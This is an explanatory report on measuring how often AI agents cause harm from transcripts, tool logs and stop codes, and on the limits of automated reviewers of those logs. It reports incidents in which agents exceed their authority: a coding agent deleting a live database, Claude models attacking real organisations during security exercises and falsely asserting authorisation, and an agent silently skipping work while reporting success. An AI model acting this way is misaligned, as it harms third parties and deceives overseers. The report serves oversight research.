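# Whether routine logs of AI agent actions can estimate how often agents cause harm

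## What do agent logs contain, and what would incidence mean?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line, a web browser or another company's programming interface, to carry out a task over many steps. While a chatbot produces text for a person to read, an agent also edits files, sends messages, makes purchases and changes databases, so a mistake can do damage before anyone notices it. The companies that build and run agents store records of what they do, mostly to find bugs, send bills, protect their networks or score benchmarks.

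Researchers might also be able to search agent logs for harmful actions (actions that damage someone's interests or exceed the agent's authority) and work out how often such actions occur, at far less cost than a new study. Whether that works depends on what each kind of log contains and on what "how often" means.

### Five records of one deletion

Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads the error message, finds that an old table of orders clashes with a recent change to the database, and runs a command that deletes the table. The test now passes, and the agent says so in its last message. But the configuration file on the programmer's laptop held the password to the shop's live database instead of the test copy, so the agent deleted a year of customer orders. The attempt, from the programmer's first instruction to the agent's last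 message, is one run.

The fullest record of the episode is the transcript, the stored sequence of instructions, model text, tool calls and tool results. It would hold the programmer's request, the exact deletion command, the database's reply and the closing message. It may also hold the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. The transcript is usually written by the scaffold, the software that wraps prompts, tools and a feedback loop around the model. The programmer may have a copy on their laptop, and the companies that sell the agent and run the model may also keep copies, all for tracing failures or investigating misuse. Even the transcript can be incomplete about what the model received. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that instructions come partly from the scaffold and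 partly from the model's provider, so piecing them together takes work.

The larger gap in the logs is the state of the world outside the run. In its guidance for engineers, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, a flight-booking agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. In the shop's case, the transcript might not show that the password opened the live database, or that a backup from the night before made the loss trivial. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, ask developers to keep details of a tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it, because activity logs can lack them.

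A tool-call log is narrower. It has one line per use of a tool, with the time, the tool's name, the arguments and usually a status code, so the deletion would appear as a command followed by a success code. Both the deployer (the business that puts the agent to work) and the tool provider can keep such a log. According to *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), the deployer's log is better for understanding how a tool affects the agent's behaviour, and the provider's is better for understanding the effects of the tool itself. Here the database server would log the deletion under the account whose password the agent used, so the entry would not show whether the agent or the programmer made it. Neither log holds the original request, so a reader cannot tell an unauthorised deletion from one that the programmer ordered. If the agent had put the deletion inside a script and then run the script, the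 deployer's log might contain only the script's name.

The shop's IT staff or its cloud host keeps a network log to diagnose outages and trace intrusions. The log would show that the laptop opened an encrypted connection to the database server and sent a few hundred bytes. A command to delete a table is shorter than many harmless queries, so the amount of data sent doesn't indicate whether a command was harmful.

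The agent's vendor holds product usage data, which it needs for billing and product decisions. The data might contain the start time, the model's name, the amount of text processed and whether the programmer accepted the result. This run was a success by those measures. Usage data don't include the agent's commands, but they may be the best of the five for counting runs, because a vendor that charges for runs has good reason to count all of them.

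A security alert is created only when an event matches a rule that somebody has already written, such as a rule against deleting any table in the live database. The shop's security team would then receive the time, the account and the name of the rule. A folder of alerts does not record the thousands of runs that triggered no alert.

### Routine and designed logs

All five are routine logs, meaning that people keep them for some purpose other than estimating the rate in question. Medical researchers have worked with such data for decades. Benchimol, Smeeth and colleagues (2015), in *The REporting of studies Conducted using Observational Routinely-collected health Data (RECORD) Statement*, define routinely collected health data as data gathered without a research question in mind, such as insurance claims and electronic patient records. In their checklist, they ask researchers to discuss the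 resulting problems, including misclassified events, missing data and eligibility rules that change over time. Agent logs can change in the same way when a software update alters what the scaffold writes to file. Whether a log is routine also depends on the question. Benchmark designers plan their transcripts carefully for scoring, but the same transcripts are routine logs for someone who wants to count database deletions.

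A designed log is a record whose fields, coverage and retention someone chose beforehand to answer a stated question. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, modelled theirs on the long-running cohort studies that follow thousands of nurses or townspeople. They enrolled 200 agents based on nine models, gave each the same 18 tasks in a closed test environment and recorded every command with its result. They defined "probing" beforehand in a written protocol, which counted, for example, opening something outside the task folder or trying something that the environment blocks. The log includes all 3,600 tasks, so the denominator is known. But Jiang and Colditz also chose the tasks, and they accept that the behaviour may be more or less frequent in deployment. Their log shows what happened among their own agents but doesn't cover the shop's agent.

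### Incidence and the numbers that resemble it

Incidence is the number of new events divided by the exposure in which they could have occurred, over a stated period:

incidence = new events in the period ÷ exposure in the period

*Measures of Risk*, a lesson from the epidemiology course of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, distinguishes two versions of incidence. An incidence proportion divides new cases by the number of people at the start, and an incidence rate divides them by the total time for which researchers observed those people. In the lesson's example, 16 of 2,100 women develop heart disease over four years, or 1.9 cases per 1,000 women per year. But many of the women left the study early, so researchers observed them for a total of only 6,400 person-years, which gives a rate of 2.5 cases per 1,000 person-years.

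Incidence for agents can be calculated with even more denominators, each giving a correct rate. Suppose the coding agent's vendor handled 100,000 runs in July, lasting 16,000 hours. Twenty runs contained an unauthorised table deletion, and four of those contained two, so there were 24 deletions. The incidence is 2.4 per 10,000 runs, or 1.5 per 1,000 hours. If only 6,000 of the runs had access to a live database, the others could not have produced the event and should be left out of the denominator, as men are for ovarian cancer in the lesson's example. The incidence among the runs at risk is then 40 per 10,000, nearly seventeen times the figure for all runs.

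*Measures of Risk* notes that person-years treat ten people followed for one year as equal to one person followed for ten, which fails if risk changes with time. Hours of agent activity have the same weakness. If agents mostly delete tables late in long runs, an hour of short runs carries less risk than the tenth hour of a long one. Jiang and Colditz count completed tasks instead of hours because models work at different speeds.

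Exposure to a hazard can be hard to determine even in a controlled experiment. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) planted hazards in the material around an agent and then checked whether the text had reached it. For one model and one hazard, an injection (planted text meant to redirect the agent), the text reached the agent in 44% of runs. The bad behaviour occurred in 10% of all runs and in 22% of the runs where the agent had received the text. With other hazards, the behaviour sometimes appeared without the planted text, since an agent can pay the wrong party unprompted. Limiting the denominator to runs where the agent received the text would exclude those events.

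In studies of agent logs, prevalence is the share of runs that contain the behaviour. In July it was 20 in 100,000, slightly below the incidence per run because two deletions in one run count once. The difference can be much larger. In medicine, prevalence includes people who were already ill, so it rises with the duration of a disease as well as with the number of new cases. Similarly, if an agent with a lasting memory once stores a note to skip backups and then follows it in 300 later runs, there is one new event, but 300 runs count towards prevalence.

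A model's propensity is how readily it takes an action under test conditions. A tester could put the coding agent in the same situation 1,000 times, with the failing test, the awkward table and the live password. If it deletes the table 50 times, its propensity under those conditions is 5%. How often this happens in ordinary work also depends on how often programmers leave live passwords in configuration files. If one ordinary run in 1,000 resembles the test, the agent would delete the table in about 5 of every 100,000 runs, but the test doesn't measure how many ordinary runs resemble it. The test may also create the behaviour it measures. Jiang and Colditz remark that an agent told to be curious demonstrates obedience, not necessarily curiosity.

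Counts of reported incidents are another source of evidence. In a real case resembling the invented deletion, a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to leave things alone. This is one of 487 incidents that Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) compiled from public disclosures in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They state that the catalogue cannot supply failure rates because it has no count of the underlying runs. It also misses cases where a shop restores its backup without disclosing the deletion. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain that raw totals mislead because a rising count can mean more reporting, more use of AI or more harm per use. They suggest stating the subject, the opportunity for harm, the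 event and the period before counting anything. The shop's vendor, for example, might ask how many tables the agent deleted without permission during July runs with access to a live database.

### Mistakes in recognising the event

Few people will read 100,000 transcripts, so an automated reviewer usually does it instead. This is a program or model that reads the transcripts and flags those that may contain the event. It makes two kinds of mistake, and the July runs can illustrate both.

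| | Run contains a deletion | Run contains none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 100 | 118 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 99,880 | 99,882 |
| Total | 20 | 99,980 | 100,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true events that the reviewer flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of event-free runs that it does not flag, here 99.9%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right, here 18 of 118, or about 15%. Even with sensitivity and specificity this high, an analyst who divided flags by runs would report almost six times the true prevalence.

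Positive predictive value also depends on how common the event is. If 2,000 of the 100,000 runs had contained a deletion, the same reviewer would have produced 1,800 correct flags and 98 false ones, so 95% of its flags would have been correct. A developer therefore cannot measure positive predictive value on a test set with many deletions and assume it holds for ordinary work.

Kirgis and colleagues, who use the machine-learning terms precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity), also use database deletion by a coding agent as their example of a rare event. They advise evaluators to concentrate on avoiding misses, since people can easily check a few flags by hand. This is sound advice for finding cases, but estimating a rate also requires knowing how many cases were missed. Staff can read the 118 flagged runs and discard the 100 false alarms, but the two missed deletions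 are among 99,882 runs that nobody has opened. Checking the flags won't show whether those runs contain two deletions or two hundred. Statisticians have formulas that correct a count for both false flags and misses, provided that someone has measured the reviewer's error rates.

### The four links

Estimating incidence from logs requires four conditions: a record of the event exists, a reviewer recognises the event in it, the analyst knows the exposure, and the logs cover the population of interest. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes four similar weak points in data that companies keep for monitoring, debugging or compliance. The paper discusses them as problems for comparing systems, but they can also make an estimated rate for a single agent unreliable.

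Losses at recording and recognition compound. If the logs contain 80% of all deletions and the reviewer catches 90% of those, the count includes 72% of all deletions, before any false flags. Recognizing harm also takes more than spotting deletion commands, because programmers ask for many deletions and regret few of them. If a count of commands is presented as a count of harm, the thing measured differs from the thing claimed, which Lin and colleagues call a construct mismatch.

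Analysts often can't count exposure directly because different parties hold the necessary facts. The vendor can count runs but may not know which of them had access to a live database, while the shop knows which systems its passwords open but can count only its own runs. Without a direct count, analysts use proxies. For deepfakes, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) derives one from the number of stars that users of the code-sharing site GitHub have given to the main open-source tools. Stars measure interest in a tool and only loosely indicate how often people use it.

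Even a very large set of logs can have poor coverage. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anyone who searched all of these logs would find a month of ordinary runs mixed with up to two years of detected violations, and would overstate the rate of violations unless they separated the two. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. The search would miss those customers' runs, and if they are the customers who connect agents to live databases, it would also miss most of the deletions.

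## Do logs show when an agent hands over or refuses?

When a coding agent deletes a table, the log contains the command, but when an agent stops to ask a question or declines a task, it may leave only ordinary text. Some of these events get their own log entry, usually because other software, such as a permission prompt or a safety filter, intervened. Those entries cover only some of what people mean by a handoff or a refusal.

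### Five kinds of handoff

A handoff is a transfer of control from an agent to a person or another agent. Suppose the online shop's agent pauses this time before deleting the old table of orders. Control could then pass in five ways.

The agent could attempt the deletion and trigger an approval request, which asks the programmer to allow or deny the command. The scaffold usually produces this request, so it can log the request, the answer and the time. The company that runs the model sees less. Its programming interface (API) returns each response with a stop reason, a short code for why the model stopped generating text. In Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, the code for a response that calls a tool is "tool_use". The developer's software then runs the tool and sends back the result. This exchange can look the same to the company whether a person read the command first or the software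 approved it automatically.

The agent could instead ask a clarifying question, such as whether the password opens the live database or the test copy. A question in plain text is a complete response, so it should end with "end_turn", the code for a response that finished naturally. A message that the job is done would end with the same code. If the scaffold gives the model a tool for asking questions, the log will contain a tool call that an analyst can count.

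The programmer could also interrupt by pressing a stop key. The scaffold can record exactly when an interruption happens, but not why.

Escalation to staff is harder to trace. If the agent opens a ticket for the shop's database administrator, the tool-call log records the ticket, but only the ticket system shows whether anybody answered. If the agent just advises the programmer to ask the administrator, the only record of the escalation is the text of the agent's message.

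Finally, the agent could delegate the problem to another agent that specialises in databases. Delegation tends to leave a clear log entry because one program has to call another. In OpenTelemetry, an open standard for how software records its own activity, the *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* call this entry "invoke_agent" and attach the agent's name and a conversation identifier where available. The entry doesn't show whether the first agent gave up control or only requested an answer. PlexusOne's *OpenTelemetry Semantic Conventions for Agentic AI*, a small independent extension of the standard, adds its own handoff fields, including a status such as "completed".

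The official standard, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, lists fields for the tool's name, its arguments, its result and the amount of text processed, but none for an approval, an escalation, a handoff or a refusal. OpenTelemetry has since moved the list to a separate repository, where the fields may change. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* points out that nothing in the conventions ties a person's approval to the particular action it authorised. Recording message text is also optional. If an agent asks a clarifying question in plain text, a log kept under the default settings will show only that the model produced some output.

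### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) tried to measure handoffs from the company's own logs of Claude Code and its public API. Claude Code is Anthropic's own coding agent, so the researchers could link its requests into whole sessions. The public API carries traffic from thousands of customers who have built their own agents, and Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which of those requests belong to the same session. The researchers drew a random sample of 998,481 individual tool calls from the API traffic.

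The researchers could not read the records themselves for privacy reasons, so they used Claude to rate each sampled call on features such as its risk and whether a person was involved. The ratings were based on the call and the instructions and conversation that preceded it. The researchers checked them against internal data where they could.

| What Anthropic measured | Counted per | Result |
|---|---|---|
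| Full automatic approval | Claude Code session | About 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Interruption by the user | Claude Code turn | 5% among users with around 10 sessions, around 9% among experienced users |
| A person involved in some way | API tool call | 73% overall; 87% on the simplest tasks, 67% on highly complex ones |
| At least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions | API tool call | 80% |
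| Irreversible action | API tool call | 0.8% |

A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Experienced users approve more actions automatically, but they also interrupt more often. Anthropic explains that newcomers check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but other explanations also fit the logs. Claude Code asks for manual approval by default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a setting they dislike. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who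 had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These people may have worked differently from casual users since their first week, in which case the figures don't show how much any one person changes.

Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude classified the reasons for its own stops in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, clarify a vague request in 13%, ask for credentials or access in 12% and seek approval in 11%. These counts don't show whether the questions were useful, and Anthropic accepts that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

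Users interrupt for different reasons, so an analyst shouldn't treat every interruption as the correction of a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%, and stopped Claude because it was slow, hanging or doing too much in 17%. In another 14%, they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If a log records only the key press, an analyst can't tell these reasons apart.

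### Whole sessions and isolated tool calls

The API figures measure something different from the Claude Code figures. For the API figures, the reviewer sees only one tool call and the conversation before it. If the shop's programmer interrupted the agent a second after the deletion, or the agent then alerted the administrator, the reviewer would not see that handoff.

Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to long runs. If 90 supervised runs make 10 tool calls each and 10 unsupervised runs make 100 each, a person is involved in 90% of the runs but only 47% of the calls (900 of 1,900). Anthropic acknowledges that its sample overrepresents deployments with many sequential calls. Its 73% figure therefore can't be read as the share of agents, or of runs, that a person supervises.

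Claude, the reviewer, was nearly always correct when it labelled a call as having no person involved, but it sometimes found a person where there was none. For example, the transcript might include a person's message only because the agent was moderating it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. These bounds cover only the involvement visible in the log. The total could be higher because, as Anthropic notes, customers may have staff who review an agent's work later, outside the API.

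About 8,000 calls in the sample (0.8%) were actions that appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most emails to customers do no harm, so 0.8% isn't the rate of harmful actions. Some of the calls may not have affected anyone, since Anthropic could not separate real use from tests and simulations.

### Why fewer interventions can mean two things

Anthropic also examined its own employees' use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on employees' most challenging tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that its staff gave the agent more autonomy and got better results.

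The fall in interventions would not support that conclusion by itself. Assume for simplicity that every intervention corrects a mistake, and that in August the agent made 600 mistakes in 100 sessions, of which people caught 540. That gives 5.4 interventions per session. If the agent improved and made only 367 mistakes in December, people who still caught 90% of them would intervene 3.3 times per session, and 37 mistakes would get through. But if the agent still made 600 mistakes and people had stopped paying close attention, they could catch 330 of them and also average 3.3. In that case 270 mistakes would get through. The count of interventions is identical, and only a separate count of mistakes can tell the two situations apart. (Reports of human drivers taking over from driverless cars have the same ambiguity.)

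The doubled success rate is some evidence of improvement, but it covers only the hardest category of task, and Claude itself judged which sessions succeeded. An agent can also succeed at a task while doing something its user would have stopped.

It is also unclear how an intervention relates to an interruption. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a follow-up based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a typical session has about four turns. If users interrupt 9% of turns, a typical session contains about 0.4 interruptions, far fewer than 3.3. Either employees' sessions are much longer than typical ones or "intervention" covers more than pressing stop. An analyst who treated the two numbers as the same measure would wrongly conclude that Anthropic's staff distrust Claude Code.

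The follow-up leaves out non-interactive use, in which no person exchanges messages with the agent. Anthropic describes such use as a substantial share of activity. Because nobody is there to interrupt these runs, including them in the total would lower a company's interruption rate even if its users supervised agents the same way as before.

### Five outcomes that resemble a refusal

A refusal is an agent's decision not to do what it was asked. The failing test at the shop could go unfixed for several reasons, only some of which are refusals.

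| What happens at the shop | Likely trace | What the trace leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes that it won't delete the table | Text, then "end_turn" | Whether the text is a refusal at all |
| A safety classifier stops the response | "refusal", with a policy category | Whether the request was in fact harmful |
| The programmer or a permission rule denies the command | A tool call that never ran | Whether a person or a rule denied it |
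| The agent gives up because it can't fix the test | Text, then "end_turn", or a length limit | Whether it was unable or unwilling |
| The agent skips part of the job and reports success | An ordinary ending | That anything is missing |

Anthropic's "refusal" stop reason mostly records blocks by safety classifiers, which are separate programs that check the text going into or coming out of a model and can cut the response off. Anthropic attributes this stop reason to its classifiers, and an accompanying field, empty for every other stop reason, identifies the policy category involved. A refusal that the model writes itself is a complete response, so it should end with "end_turn", as successful runs do. Counting "refusal" values would therefore miss the model's own decisions to refuse.

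Even these blocks are easy to overlook. The API returns them as normal responses with the usual HTTP success code, so they don't appear in a log of errors. When a developer submits many requests as a batch, Anthropic marks a refused request as "succeeded" and records the refusal in the stop reason. The classifier can also act after the model has started to answer. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* shows a response that ends with this stop reason after part of a greeting, so someone reading the stored text might not recognize it as a refusal. Developers who use the company's toolkit for building agents can find the stop reason in the toolkit's result messages, according to Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons*.

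OpenAI's equivalent field has different values. *FinishReason*, documentation from the company Featherless for software that follows OpenAI's chat format, lists four: "stop" when the model finished on its own, "tool_calls" when it requested a tool, "length" when it hit a limit, and "content_filter" when the provider withheld content. None of these marks a refusal in the model's own words, so an analyst would have to look for that elsewhere in the response.

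Developers who use several providers often convert these codes into a common format, and the conversion can erase a refusal. OpenTelemetry's Python code lists five standard finish reasons, none of them for refusal, though the field accepts other text. In Microsoft's .NET code, *Common\OtelMessageSerializer.cs* keeps separate values for length limits, content filters and tool calls, and writes every other reason as "stop". If Anthropic's "refusal" reached that code unchanged, the log would record it as an ordinary finish.

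Retries also make the refusal rate depend on whether responses or tasks are counted. Anthropic advises developers to send a refused request to another of its models, which can usually answer it. If it does, the task produces one refusal and one answer, so the refusal rate is 50% per response and zero per completed task. If a user rewords a blocked request four times and gives up after being refused each time, that counts as five refused responses but one refused task.

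A denied tool call is nearly the opposite of a refusal, because the agent tried to act and someone else stopped it. The transcript usually contains the attempted command followed by a message that it did not run. The wording of that message depends on the scaffold, so an analyst has to learn it for each product before counting denied calls.

An agent's inability to do a task is harder to distinguish from its unwillingness. In its follow-up on Claude Code, Anthropic calls a session abandoned if it ran into trouble, Claude judged it a failure and it produced no lines of code. Among troubled sessions, 19% of those with novice users were abandoned, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Anthropic attributes this to inexperienced users giving up sooner. But a session could also count as abandoned if the agent refused, the user protested and no code followed. The measure is reasonable for studying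 expertise, but it would be a poor measure of how often agents refuse tasks or are unable to do them.

Quiet partial compliance is the hardest to find. Suppose the programmer asks the agent to remove all old customer tables, and the agent leaves one alone because it seems important. If the agent mentions this in its closing message, it has told the user about a partial refusal. If it reports only that the work is finished, an analyst would have to compare the request with the commands and then with the database itself to find the omission. Even then, the agent might have overlooked the table. Its chain of thought could help, but in an assessment of four security incidents involving its models, Anthropic warns that language models don't always put everything they are thinking into that text.

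### Keywords and model reviewers

The stop reason doesn't capture refusals written in text, so an analyst has to search the text for them. The easiest way is to look for phrases such as "I can't" or "I won't", but this works better for chatbots than for agents. A coding agent writes "I can't find the file" or "I can't reproduce the error" during normal work, and its tool results contain many messages about denied permissions. The search would also miss a sentence like "I've left the orders table as it is", which may be a refusal but contains none of the usual phrases.

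A model that reads the whole transcript can use the context to tell these apart, but someone still has to check its labels. Anthropic's follow-up compared some of its classifier's labels with telemetry, the measurements that software records automatically. More than 90% of the sessions that the classifier labelled as creating or modifying code showed code changes in the telemetry. Telemetry can't check refusals in text the same way because they leave no mechanical trace, so the high agreement on code doesn't show that the classifier labels refusals accurately.

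The practical alternative is to have people label a sample of runs, including runs that neither method flagged, and measure the sensitivity and specificity of both methods. The sample should come from the agent under study. A keyword list that works on one model's apologies may fail on another model's phrasing, so the measured refusal rate would change with the writing style.

### A model that could not stop its task

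A summary can leave out even an explicit attempt to stop. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The prompt described an environment without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic found the run months later in its stored transcripts and reports that the model "broke into third parties after being unable to abort its task".

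An attempt to abort can fail because the harness, the test software that gives the model its task and runs its commands, has no instruction for ending early. Suppose the model outputs a request to abort, and the harness treats it as an ordinary message and prompts the model to continue. The model repeats the request seven more times and eventually uses up its token budget, the cap on how much text it may process, and the harness closes the session.

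A summary of end states would list this run as unsolved, with the budget exhausted. A model that worked to the same limit without trying to stop would get the same entry. Counting end states gives no refusals, counting runs with an attempt to abort gives one, and counting attempts gives eight. All three counts are correct, but the last two require the transcript. The summary would also omit the break-in.

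In another incident in Anthropic's assessment, an internal research model broke into outside accounts, realised that its surroundings were real, and stopped its attack. When the researchers re-ran the model from points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most reruns, so they think the good outcome may have been luck. Here too, an end state of "unsolved" would hide both the decision to stop and the attack before it. The full transcript records both, but a single run cannot show how likely the model is to stop again.

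### How many requests warranted refusal?

Even if an analyst counts every refusal correctly, the refusal rate across all runs is hard to interpret, because most requests should not be refused.

Suppose an agent receives 10,000 requests in June, of which 200 warrant refusal. It refuses 160 of those and, by mistake, 40 harmless ones, so its refusal rate is 2%. In July it receives another 10,000 requests, but only 50 warrant refusal, perhaps because the vendor has banned some abusive customers. The agent refuses 40 of those and another 40 harmless ones, so the rate drops to 0.8%. The agent would seem much more compliant from its overall rate, although in both months it refused 80% of the requests it should have and about 0.4% of the rest.

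An agent that refuses 20 harmful requests and 180 harmless ones also has a refusal rate of 2%, but it is more dangerous and more annoying than the June agent. To tell the two agents apart, we need separate refusal rates for requests that warranted refusal and requests that didn't. Someone has to judge the requests the agent accepted as well as those it refused to calculate these rates. Anthropic's policy categories don't provide those judgments, since they exist only where a classifier has already intervened.

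For agents, the judgement also depends on more than the first message. The shop's programmer made a harmless request to fix a failing test, and deleting the table became unacceptable only because the password opened the live database. Similarly, the cybersecurity exercise was legitimate as long as its targets were simulated. The exposure for a refusal rate should therefore include every point in a run where the agent should have stopped. Some of those points depend on facts about the outside world that the transcript may not contain.

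## Can a harmful action be recognised from its log?

A harmful action usually leaves a clear entry in a transcript, unlike a refusal in ordinary prose, but it is much harder to tell from the entry that the action was harmful.

### One command, several meanings

The command that deleted the shop's orders would have looked the same in the log if the programmer had asked for it, if the password had opened the test copy, or if the shop had restored the table within minutes. To judge whether the command was harmful, a reader has to know if anyone authorised it, if it ran on live data, and what happened afterwards.

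The four security incidents in Anthropic's assessment, which it disclosed in July and September 2026, show how hard it can be to recognise a harmful action from its log. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of information. In each case, a configuration mistake let the model reach real organisations' systems.

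*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an exercise in which Claude Opus 4.7 was instructed to attack a fictional company. After about 1,800 actions against that company, the model found a real one with a nearly identical name and attacked it too. Authorisation was unclear because the exercise instructed models to break in, but none of the prompts listed the systems they were allowed to attack. Asking the agent doesn't help much. When Anthropic paused the transcript and asked Opus 4.7 whether it had authorisation, it answered yes in 75% of samples. When Anthropic then asked who had granted it, the model accepted every time that it had no permission.

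The transcripts clearly but wrongly indicated that the targets were not real, because Anthropic's prompt had told the models that they had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither the company nor its partner knew about the mistake at the time. A reviewer who trusted the prompt would have treated every action as part of a simulation. Realistic details in the transcript wouldn't have proved that the targets were real, since designers of these exercises often add such details on purpose.

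Knowing that an agent's internet connection was real does not establish whether its actions were authorised. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

The consequences of an action are often recorded outside the agent's log. During its incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to inspect them, though one leaked credentials that the model then used. A count of installations would not distinguish these companies from 15 unsuspecting businesses. The victims' records may not help either, because the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by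 the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

Harm can also be smaller than a log suggests. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications through a US State Department website, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian-language news report. All 20 were incomplete and nobody processed them. A log of submitted forms would look the same if officials had spent time processing them.

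### What an investigator would ask for

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan's paper on incident analysis lists 18 kinds of information that help to explain an incident. Seven describe the agent's activity, such as prompts, reasoning and actions. Four cover the system's documentation and configuration, and seven concern the tools the agent used. Much of the missing context for the shop's deletion is information about tools.

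| Question | What the shop's transcript contains | What Ezell and colleagues would add |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone authorise it? | A request to fix a failing test | How the agent gained access, and which accounts and permissions the user gave it |
| Was the database live? | A password and a successful connection | Which tool it was, and which data and services it opened |
| What followed? | A passing test | The tool's state before, during and after its use |

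The table has no separate entry for whether a system is live or simulated, so an investigator would have to infer this from the tool's description and configuration, which is where Anthropic's exercises went wrong.

Some of the missing facts were never in the agent's log. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent that operates a web browser and stores screenshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Users may also be the only people who know which permissions they granted, so the paper suggests that developers ask them to volunteer such details in advance or when an incident occurs.

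This suits the paper's purpose of finding the causes of an incident that somebody has already noticed. Estimating a rate first requires determining whether an incident occurred. The coding agent's vendor could ask the programmers behind the 118 flagged runs in July whether they had wanted the deletion, but it could hardly ask about all 100,000 runs. Programmers who had lost data would also have more reason to reply, so harmful deletions might be overrepresented in the replies.

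### Building a reviewer and measuring its mistakes

Kirgis and colleagues recommend that an evaluator start building an automated reviewer by writing a definition, which they call a rubric. The evaluator starts with a general question, reads example transcripts to learn what complicates the answer, and then turns the question into necessary and sufficient conditions.

For the shop, the general question might be whether the agent destroyed data it should have left alone. A few dozen transcripts would probably include agents that delete temporary tables they have just created, and others that delete a table to rebuild it a second later. The definition might then require that the agent deleted a table it had not created, that the database was live, that nobody had requested or approved the deletion, and that the agent did not restore the table in the same run.

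The reviewer also has to see everything the definition mentions. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer needs the full instructions to judge whether an agent cheated on a task. Similarly, if the transcript doesn't identify the live database, the reviewer can't tell whether the second condition is met. The analyst must then find out from the shop which database was live, or drop the condition and count something broader, such as all unapproved deletions.

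Next, people label a sample of transcripts by hand, and the evaluator revises the definition until the reviewer's labels mostly match theirs. The match on this sample will overstate how well the reviewer does on new transcripts, because the evaluator has adjusted the wording to fit those in the sample. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend a final comparison on a held-out set that the evaluator has not used for revisions. They suggest balancing this set across the classes so that the rarer label is well represented.

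Calculating error rates directly from a sample with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged runs can be misleading. Suppose a reviewer flags 500 of 10,000 runs. People then read 100 flagged runs and 100 unflagged runs, and find the event in 80 of the flagged runs and 2 of the unflagged ones.

| | In the 200 runs that people read | Scaled up to all 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Events that the reviewer flagged | 80 | 400 |
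| Events that it missed | 2 | 190 |
| False flags | 20 | 100 |
| Event-free runs that it left alone | 98 | 9,310 |
| False-negative rate (missed events ÷ all events) | 2% | 32% |
| False-positive rate (false flags ÷ all event-free runs) | 17% | 1% |

Across all the runs, the reviewer misses about a third of the events and rarely raises a false alarm. In the sample, it seems to catch nearly everything and to raise many false alarms, because people read only one in every 95 unflagged runs. The estimate of 190 missed events rests on two transcripts, so one more or one fewer would change it by 95.

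Evaluators need to report the two error rates separately. This reviewer labels 97% of all runs correctly, but a reviewer that never flagged anything would label 94% correctly.

The labels used for comparison can be wrong too. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents handle customer requests under an airline's written policy. They gave two language models the full transcripts and the official answers, but not the scores, and asked whether each result should pass. After checking every task by hand, they concluded that 25 of the 50 were flawed. In nine of these, the official answer conflicted with the policy. A reviewer that always agreed with the official answers would have repeated those mistakes.

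### What a check of flagged logs leaves out

Many developers check only the transcripts that were flagged. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks with nine models. They searched some of the transcripts with Docent, which uses language models to find transcripts that match a written definition. Their main set of definitions covered six subjects, including violated instructions, failed tool calls and shortcuts, and they applied it to 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks.

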